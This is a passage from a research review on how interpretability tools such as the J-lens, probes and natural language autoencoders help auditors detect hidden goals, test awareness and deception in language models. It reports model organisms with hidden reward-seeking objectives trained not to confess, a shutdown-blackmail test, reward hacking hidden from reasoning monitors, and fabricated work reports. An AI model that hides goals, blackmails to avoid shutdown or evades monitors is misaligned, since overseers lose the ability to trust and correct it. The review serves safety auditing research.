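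This could be a sign of deceptive intent, as the researchers suggest, but at least part of the signal may come from the subject of the documents. The words were already common after the training on documents, before reinforcement learning had rewarded any cheating. Later cheating made them more frequent, and safety training made them somewhat less so. The words were absent on prompts that had nothing to do with code, but that doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because both the documents and the misbehaviour were about code.

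The other model organism, from Marks and colleagues, had a hidden objective to exploit the biases of reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Gurnee and colleagues asked it for a banana bread recipe, a description of itself and the product of 17 and 23, among other things. *Reward* or *bias* appeared among the top 25 words on all three kinds of prompt, most often where the model could exploit a bias. Neither word appeared in a baseline model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens found neither even in the misaligned model.

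An auditor who knew nothing about the objective would have had an excellent lead. But multiplication gives the model no obvious way to raise its score from a biased reward model, so the words that appear there may show only that training left the topic active everywhere. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda is very impressed by this result but raises the same worry about model organisms, in which the narrow subject of training may be constantly active. He is less impressed by the result with the coding model because he suspects that such broad misalignment is easy to detect.

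### An objection the model does not voice

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes without an agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or lower food costs. When they then started its reply with the option it had rejected, *BUT* appeared in the J-lens readings. Of the J-lens results, this one comes closest to an attitude.

In control tests, the researchers made the model begin with a wrong capital city, or with an implausible choice by someone else, such as a cost-of-living campaigner wanting higher food prices. *False* and *despite* appeared in those cases too, but the strong *BUT* appeared only when the model had to go against its own preference, so it is more than a general sign of error. The base model, which had not gone through posttraining, showed the strong *BUT* much less.

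An auditor would have learned nothing about the model's preference from the reply. In 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected, and in 11% it stopped. Still, the researchers already knew the preference because they had asked for it, and they could not have inferred it from *BUT* alone.

It can also be unclear whose reaction a reading reflects. Gurnee and colleagues cite work in which the same internal directions encoded an emotion whether it belonged to the user, a fictional character or the assistant. They also found that after posttraining, the assistant's reactions appear in readouts from the user's part of the text. When a user said they had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol and no longer felt pain, the base model's readout contained *pain* and *feels*, while the posttrained model's contained *unsafe* and *WARNING*. An auditor who assumed that the readout described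 the user would be wrong about the posttrained model.

### Considering blackmail, and recognising a test

In the staged blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. By the time it was due to reply, the readout contained *leverage*, *threatening*, *murder* and *solution*. But the model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs across six versions of the scenario. The words evidently reflected an opportunity that the model didn't take, so an auditor who read them as a plan would have been wrong about what it did.

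Ablating *fake*, *fictional* and related words reduced the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test from 71% to 3%. With these words ablated, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most of the other runs it still refused, often because it considered blackmail wrong, so recognising the test was probably not the only cause of its good behaviour.

Nanda is cautious about this experiment because the ablation may mainly stop the model from writing words like "test", and what it writes affects what it does next. He still expects unspoken recognition to have some effect, because the model didn't blackmail anyone in the roughly 52 original runs where it never mentioned a test. At the rate seen after ablation, we would expect about four blackmail attempts in those runs, so zero is weak evidence that unspoken recognition mattered as well.

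For a more systematic measure, Gurnee and colleagues used

score = average log-probability of *fictional* and *simulation* − average log-probability of 100 unrelated words

as given by the J-lens. Rewriting tests to look more like real use lowered the average score on all eleven sets of tests they tried. But of sixteen evaluations, only ten scored higher than ordinary Claude conversations, so a low score doesn't show that the model takes a test for real.

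### Reading preferences directly

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a state that represents how much a model favours something. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose between pairs of tasks, and calculated a utility for each task, which is higher the more the model's choices favour it. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities:

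predicted utility = *w*·*x* + *b*

Here *x* is the activation at the end of the task description, *b* is a constant, and *w* is what the researchers call the preference vector. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The correlations stayed above 0.8 on topics they had left out of training.

The team tested whether the probe had only learned which kinds of task the models tend to choose by keeping the tasks the same and changing the model's role. Gemma's preference scores were 4.52 points higher for benign tasks than for harmful ones when it acted as the usual assistant, but 1.15 points higher for harmful tasks when it played an evil character. A comparison probe that used a separate text encoder also showed a smaller gap under the evil persona, but no reversal. So the preference vector seems to follow what the current character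 favours, which a concept such as *harm* can't reveal by itself.

The vector also affected Gemma's choices. The researchers added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Gemma chose the first task between about 1% and 99% of the time, depending on the strength and sign of the steering, while a random direction had no effect. For Gemma, then, there is evidence of both kinds that Chalmers describes, information and use.

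On Qwen, the same kind of steering hardly worked, although the probe predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Llama 3.1 8B when instructions conflict. The direction that best separated the cases scored only 0.156 on the study's measure of steering, while an average of four weaker probes scored 0.530. Reading a preference accurately therefore doesn't show that the model chooses on that basis.

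The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, so it may represent something closer to general approval. Gilg and colleagues don't claim that it is the only such direction. In a version of Qwen trained to act as a sadist, the probe from the ordinary assistant was essentially useless. This is a serious limitation, because an auditor is looking for that kind of change in values. Choosing between two tasks is also much simpler than pursuing a goal, which should persist through many steps and lead the model to look for new ways to achieve it.

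### Do internal readings help auditors find what is hidden?

An auditing game tests this by giving investigators a model with a secret to discover. Marks and colleagues ran one with four teams who didn't know about the reward-model objective, and three of them found it. Because the same people can't play again once they know the answer, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and built 56 models to investigate.

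Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or planting flaws in code for reward functions. Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents about it. Each was then trained not to confess, by one of two methods. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

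| Tool available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Automated prompts that start the model's reply for it | 51.6% |
| Automated prompts that make the model write the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Automated prompts that make the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools don't use activations. Tools that read or change internal states raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on comparable models that had learned from conversations, and they lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing.

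Investigators didn't always guess a model's secret correctly, even when a tool gave them a good reading. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given tests. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. They did better with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. They found its secret in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. With two of the automated prompting tools, they found it in 15 runs each.

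Sheshadri and colleagues published these results before the J-lens and natural language autoencoders were available, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the same readings. The benchmark also mostly tests whether an investigator can name a behaviour. An investigator can name flattery without knowing whether the model has a goal of being liked or just a habit of giving compliments.

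Gurnee and colleagues later gave an investigator, Opus 4.6, different readers and asked it to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts. The investigator did about as well with the J-lens as with a natural language autoencoder on four transcripts, but scored lower with the J-lens on the other two (4.5 against 10.0 and 6.0 against 9.9). In the transcript with the lowest score, the J-lens showed *reward*, *contestant* and *rejection*, which was too little for the investigator to conclude that the model suspected a test. The comparison is biased towards the autoencoder, though, because the claims counted as correct came from the autoencoder's own readings.

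### Readings in release decisions

Anthropic uses internal readings in its pre-release checks, but it gives other reasons for its main decisions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour alignment review, the company's first before letting staff use a model widely. The later assessment included analyses of the model's internals, covering destructive actions and unspoken test awareness. According to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, these analyses found signs that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite. In one case where the model cheated on a training task, Anthropic reports that a natural language autoencoder's output suggested it was thinking about how to avoid detection. But Anthropic withheld the model from general release because of its hacking skills.

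Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, raises the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It bases the change on models' behaviour in recent incidents during cybersecurity tests, rather than on readings of the models' internals. Readings matter more to the company's argument about problems it hasn't observed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on its alignment assessments to conclude that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

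*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in the Mythos Preview system card, reports that steering the model towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while steering it towards negative emotions made them rarer. Labels such as *calm* or *happy* would therefore have misled an auditor who took them as signs that destructive actions were less likely.

### Leads are easier to get than confirmation

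Nanda expects the J-lens to be better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. The made-up search results are his best example, because he would not have thought of a prompt injection on a first reading of the transcript. He also expects many false positives and wants data on how often they occur.

In audits of Opus 4.6, a natural language autoencoder flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken awareness of a test. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the J-lens score for test awareness achieved 0.853 at distinguishing these positions from the rest. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that catches half of the flagged positions would also pick out about 6,500 others, or 65 for each one it catches. Some of these others might be real cases that the autoencoder missed, but an auditor would have to check thousands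 of positions to find out.

Model organisms don't give a reliable error rate for ordinary models either. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's representations, whereas a goal that emerges gradually in normal training might be more spread out. Success on a model organism may therefore depend partly on recognising traces of recent training.

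### Testing whether a model pursues a goal or only knows about it

A better experiment would give several models the same knowledge of a goal and make only one of them pursue it. Researchers could train three models on the same documents about a reward model that gives higher scores to answers with chocolate. The informed model gets only these documents. The habitual model also sees many recipes with chocolate. The appeasing model is also trained with a reward model whose preferences keep changing and are always explained in advance, so adding chocolate every time would not reliably earn high scores.

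The researchers then tell each model either that the reward model likes chocolate or that it now dislikes it, and ask for banana bread. They calculate

pursuit = P(chocolate | liked) − P(chocolate | disliked)

The habitual model might add chocolate 80% of the time in both cases, and the informed model 5% of the time in both, so both would score zero. The appeasing model might drop from 80% to 5%, for a score of 0.75. The score measures how much a model adjusts its actions to its beliefs about what will be rewarded, which a single recipe can't show. If the informed model also scores well above zero, the models are probably treating the information as an instruction, and the researchers need a less obvious way to convey it.

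An auditor who doesn't know which model is which would then examine their activations on unrelated prompts. If *reward* appears equally often in all three models' readouts, the J-lens is detecting knowledge of the goal. If it appears much more often in the appeasing model's, the readout contains some information about whether a model pursues the goal, and the researchers can estimate how often it would wrongly flag the other two.

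An intervention could test whether the model uses that state. Ablating *reward* might bring the pursuit score to zero only because it removes the model's knowledge of what the reward model scores highly, so the researchers should check that the model can still answer questions about those scores. They could also leave the concept alone and subtract a preference vector from the activations for "a high reward", as Gilg and colleagues did with tasks. If the model could still describe how to get the reward but stopped pursuing it, the change in preference would be the likely cause. If the model kept pursuing it, the result would be weaker evidence, because steering had little effect on Qwen.

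The same test should use a route to reward that was absent from training, such as editing the file that holds the model's score. A habit of adding chocolate wouldn't lead the model to do that. If the appeasing model took that route and the intervention stopped it from doing so, the researchers would have good evidence that they had found a state involved in pursuing reward.

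## Does the mapping hold when a model is trained further?

Suppose an auditor has found the state behind a model's pursuit of reward and confirmed it with interventions. If the developer then fine-tunes the model on customer-service conversations, the auditor's reader may stop working. The direction for *reward* may drift until the old vector no longer detects it. The model may learn a new concept, such as a company's own satisfaction score, that isn't in the reader's vocabulary. Or the pursuit of reward may become automatic and run outside the J-space, where the J-lens can't detect it.

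### How quickly a fixed reader goes out of date

Drift is the easiest of these problems to measure. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small chat models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to tell unsafe requests from similar harmless ones. Duan then updated the models and tested the probes again without retraining them.

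Compressing a model's weights to save memory lowered a probe's score by at least 0.05 in only 1 to 3% of cases, on the usual scale where 0.5 is chance. Fine-tuning lowered it that much in 43 to 54% of cases and left about one probe in seven below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. Probes for personal information failed most often. Probes for unsafe requests mostly kept working, even though some of the fine-tuning targeted refusals, so the subject of the training doesn't reliably predict which probes need checking.

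The information itself usually survived. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The old probes could also be saved without any labelled examples. Duan ran the same prompts through both versions of a model and fitted a matrix *A* so that

*A* *h*′(*x*) ≈ *h*(*x*)

where *h*(*x*) is the old model's activation on prompt *x* and *h*′(*x*) is the new model's. The old probe then reads *A* *h*′(*x*). This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The bar was low, since recovering half the loss was enough, but the repaired probes for harmful requests and personal information scored within 0.01 of their original level.

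For this repair, an auditor needs the old model and prompts that cover the concept in question. A map fitted on ordinary prompts describes how ordinary activations moved, but a state that becomes active only when the model could sabotage something might have moved differently.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports faster drift in small networks. Probe performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, and a similar map restored it in all nine cases. Rotating the activation space undid only about half of the drift. Since rotation preserves distances, training must also have changed the distances between states. Anyone who matches concepts by distance would have to allow for that.

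### An old translator on a new model

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is expensive to train, so it would help if one NLA worked for many fine-tuned versions of a model. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four released NLAs and 12 fine-tuned models. Each model had learned to hint at a secret word (*moon*, *ship* or *snow*) without saying it. Without being retrained, the NLAs named the secret word at 14 to 27% of text positions.

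To check whether the describing model was guessing the word from the hints, the researchers looked only at text that was identical for all three secrets, such as a question asking what the secret word is. The model's own word appeared in the descriptions there at 12 to 25% of positions, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations. The word also appeared in descriptions of activations from the user's message, before the model had written any hint.

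This result is compatible with the failures Duan found, because a probe has to rank all prompts correctly, while an NLA can miss the secret at three quarters of positions and still reveal it. Torrielli and colleagues also didn't train new NLAs on the fine-tuned models for comparison, so it is unclear how much the old ones missed.

The original model already had the concept *moon*, and fine-tuning only gave it a new use. Ordinary posttraining also gives existing concepts new uses. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test in which a model copies a sentence while trying not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model usually fails. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in the J-lens readout in 93% of trials with the posttrained model, compared with 17% with the base model. *Damn* appeared in 82% of trials with the posttrained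 model and 30% with the base model.

The J-lens could show that reaction because the tokenizer has words for it. If fine-tuning created a concept with no matching token, the J-lens would return the closest words. That concept might show up in the part of the new activations that the best map from the old ones can't reproduce, but that part would also contain noise.

### Which positions repay inspection

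NLA descriptions are slow to write, so auditors have to choose which positions of a long transcript to read. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million descriptions, covering every position in four collections of transcripts that involved hidden instructions, hijacking attempts, lies or secret words. Another language model judged whether each description was about the threat. The researchers then looked for a way to predict, with little compute, which positions would produce relevant descriptions.

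They tried 13 signals from the model's computation, such as its uncertainty about the next token. A simpler method used only the layout of the chat: who is speaking, how far into the message a token is, and whether it belongs to the formatting between the user's message and the reply. Layout predicted relevance better than the best single signal in 12 of 14 combinations of model and collection.

Reading only the 5% of positions that layout ranked highest kept 99.5% of the success rate of reading every position when the target was hidden instructions, and 95.8% when it was secret words. Choosing positions at random kept 76.1% and 59.4%, respectively. Layout helped less with lies, keeping 81.3%, because the evidence was spread over the whole conversation.

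"Success" here means getting at least one description about the threat, even if its details are wrong. When the researchers required three such descriptions, the figures for hidden instructions and secret words fell to 78.5% and 56.8%. Since descriptions often contain false details, an auditor would want more than one. The layout method also learns from labelled examples of the threat, which an auditor who doesn't know what to look for won't have. Using part of the budget on random positions would be sensible, in case further training has moved the content.

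### Training that writes words into the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic have also changed what the J-lens shows, using a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on ten thousand tasks, stopped it at a random point in each, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce a good answer, they showed the model principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. They then trained the model to give the same answer without seeing the principles. They trained it only on these answers, not on its work on the tasks.

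In one test, the model had to summarise its progress after taking over from an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one. A grader scored each summary from 0, for admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. Reflection training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked the model to reflect during the test. After this training, words such as *ethical*, *honestly* and *truth* were more common in the J-space. Ablating 176 such words raised the trained model's average to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25.

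The second test gave the model a professional role with a hidden instruction to deceive the user. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and ablation raised it to 0.23. But ablation also raised the untrained model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48. With the words ablated in both models, the trained model still scored 0.25 lower than the untrained one, compared with 0.33 lower without ablation. Most of the improvement on this test therefore seems to depend on something other than the ablated words. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda also considers the training weak evidence for the J-lens account in particular, because other theories of how models work could have motivated the same method.

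If developers can put *honest* into a model's readout, it is less clear what an auditor can conclude from finding it there. Suppose that before training, the word appears in 60% of cases where the model goes on to be honest and in 10% of cases where it doesn't, making it six times as likely in an honest case. If training raises these figures to 90% and 75%, the word is only 1.2 times as likely in an honest case and provides almost no evidence of honesty, even if the model has become more honest overall. An auditor would have to measure both rates again after training.

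When the implanted words were ablated, Haiku was nearly as dishonest in its summaries as it had been before the training, so the training seems to have restrained the tendency to be dishonest without removing it. Later fine-tuning that weakened those words might bring the dishonesty back.

### When a clean reading becomes the target

Reflection training rewarded what the model said when asked, and the researchers used the J-lens only to examine the result. A developer who trained against the readings themselves might no longer be able to rely on them as a check.

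Baker and colleagues (2025), cited by Dingeto, trained a model against a monitor that read its written reasoning. The model kept gaming its reward and learned to hide how it did so. Activations might respond differently to a penalty than written text does. But if an overseer penalised *deceive* in a J-lens readout, the word could likewise become rarer without the model deceiving anyone less.

Dingeto found a related problem in small networks. After training pulled a network's activations towards the versions that a reader had rebuilt from its own descriptions, newly trained probes could no longer recover details that had been readable before, although the network predicted text as well as ever. The training removes whatever the reader leaves out, because those details make the original and rebuilt activations differ. A model might also learn to hide content from a reader deliberately, and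 repairs designed for ordinary drift may not reveal that.

### Training a model to stay readable

Dingeto therefore proposes training the model itself to keep chosen content readable. The method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors to one of the model's layers and trains them together with the model:

total loss = text-prediction loss + *w* × predictor loss

The predictors learn to predict facts that researchers can check, such as whether a word occurred earlier in the text, and *w* sets how much this counts. Because the predictors and the model could adapt to each other, Dingeto measures success with new probes not used in the training.

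In Pythia 160M, a small language model, these probes detected 64 chosen words with scores of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in an ordinary copy. The text-prediction loss rose by 0.010 nats, an increase too small to distinguish from zero, so the model gave each correct token about 1% less probability on average. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or 13 to 18% less probability.

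Dingeto also tests individual claims in an NLA's descriptions, much as Šekrst and Geld suggest, by changing one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the rebuilt activation matches the original. For a released NLA, the match clearly depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The test misses some real dependence, so the true share is probably higher.

A false claim can also pass this test. In one of Dingeto's template stories, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The NLA's description put her in a market with a mirror, and changing either word made the match worse. The two halves of the NLA had developed a private code in which "mirror" helped rebuild the activation but didn't mean a mirror. A separately trained rebuilding model made such codes detectable, because its results hardly depended on the code words. When Dingeto trained the story model with RECAP, new NLAs described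 the chosen content almost perfectly, and the codes disappeared.

The results on Pythia were more modest. New descriptions of the chosen words were true 44 to 46% of the time, up from 6%. The probes were more useful than the descriptions. They separated true claims from false ones with a score of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. RECAP did not improve results for words outside the chosen list.

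Most of the effect was gone after 250 steps of fine-tuning without the predictors. This is worse than the drift Duan measured, because even new probes could no longer read the content well. Applying the predictor loss at every tenth step preserved most of the effect.

RECAP would be hard to apply to goals. Dingeto could check whether a word had occurred in a text, but nobody has a reliable list of a model's goals to train the predictors on. The chosen content may also have no influence on behaviour, since the model behaved almost the same when Dingeto replaced that content in the activations.

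### Models that reason in vectors

All these readers benefit from the fact that current chatbots reason largely in text. After each step, the model turns its final vector into a token and reads that token back in. In the kind of latent reasoning model that *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes, the vector itself becomes the next input:

*e*(*t* + 1) = *g*(*h*(*t*))

Here *h*(*t*) is the model's vector at step *t*, and *g* either leaves it unchanged or applies a learned function to it. The model never has to put its reasoning into words, so the vectors could in principle stop corresponding to words.

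So far the mapping has mostly held. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studied two small models, GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B, each trained in two ways to reason in six vectors. One problem asks how long Carmen spends on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The logit lens decoded the numbers 30, 40 and 70 from the vectors, in the right order.

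They then searched for a complete correct solution in the ten highest-ranked tokens of each vector, also allowing numbers from the question. They found one for 65 to 93% of the problems the models answered correctly and 24 to 36% of those the models got wrong. Solutions to other problems turned up in only 2 to 8% of cases, so chance explains few of these matches.

The vectors contained less than a written solution would. When the researchers disallowed numbers from the question, the share for correct answers fell to between 8 and 17% in three of the four models. Those models stored intermediate results but usually not the numbers that went into them, and signs such as "+" rarely appeared. On logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answers without reasoning vectors, so those vectors held little reasoning to read.

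To recover a solution without knowing it in advance, Dilgren and Wiegreffe changed a number in the question and checked whether the matching intermediate result changed as expected. For one version of GPT-2, this confirmed a full solution for 93% of correct answers when one of three such checks had to succeed at each step, and for 67% when all three had to. With the same training method, the share was up to 49 percentage points lower for the larger Llama model. With the other training method, the share differed little between the two models.

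*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) also reports causal evidence. Adjusting the reasoning vectors along directions found by probes improved the models' answers without retraining. In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026), a model reasons in a fixed set of learned symbols, which a decoder turns back into sentences. The decoder sometimes writes "Ethan" for "Eliza" or "miles" for "meters". The paper calls such errors inconsequential, which may be fair for a maths problem, but a wrong name matters to an auditor who needs to know who is deceiving whom.

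Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied models that had learned from written solutions, which probably kept the models' vectors close to words. They warn that models with a weaker tie to language may be harder to read, and Nanda expects that extensive training in vector-based reasoning could move the vectors far from directions that match human language. Repeating the search for solutions during such training would show whether the solutions become harder to find as the model's answers improve.
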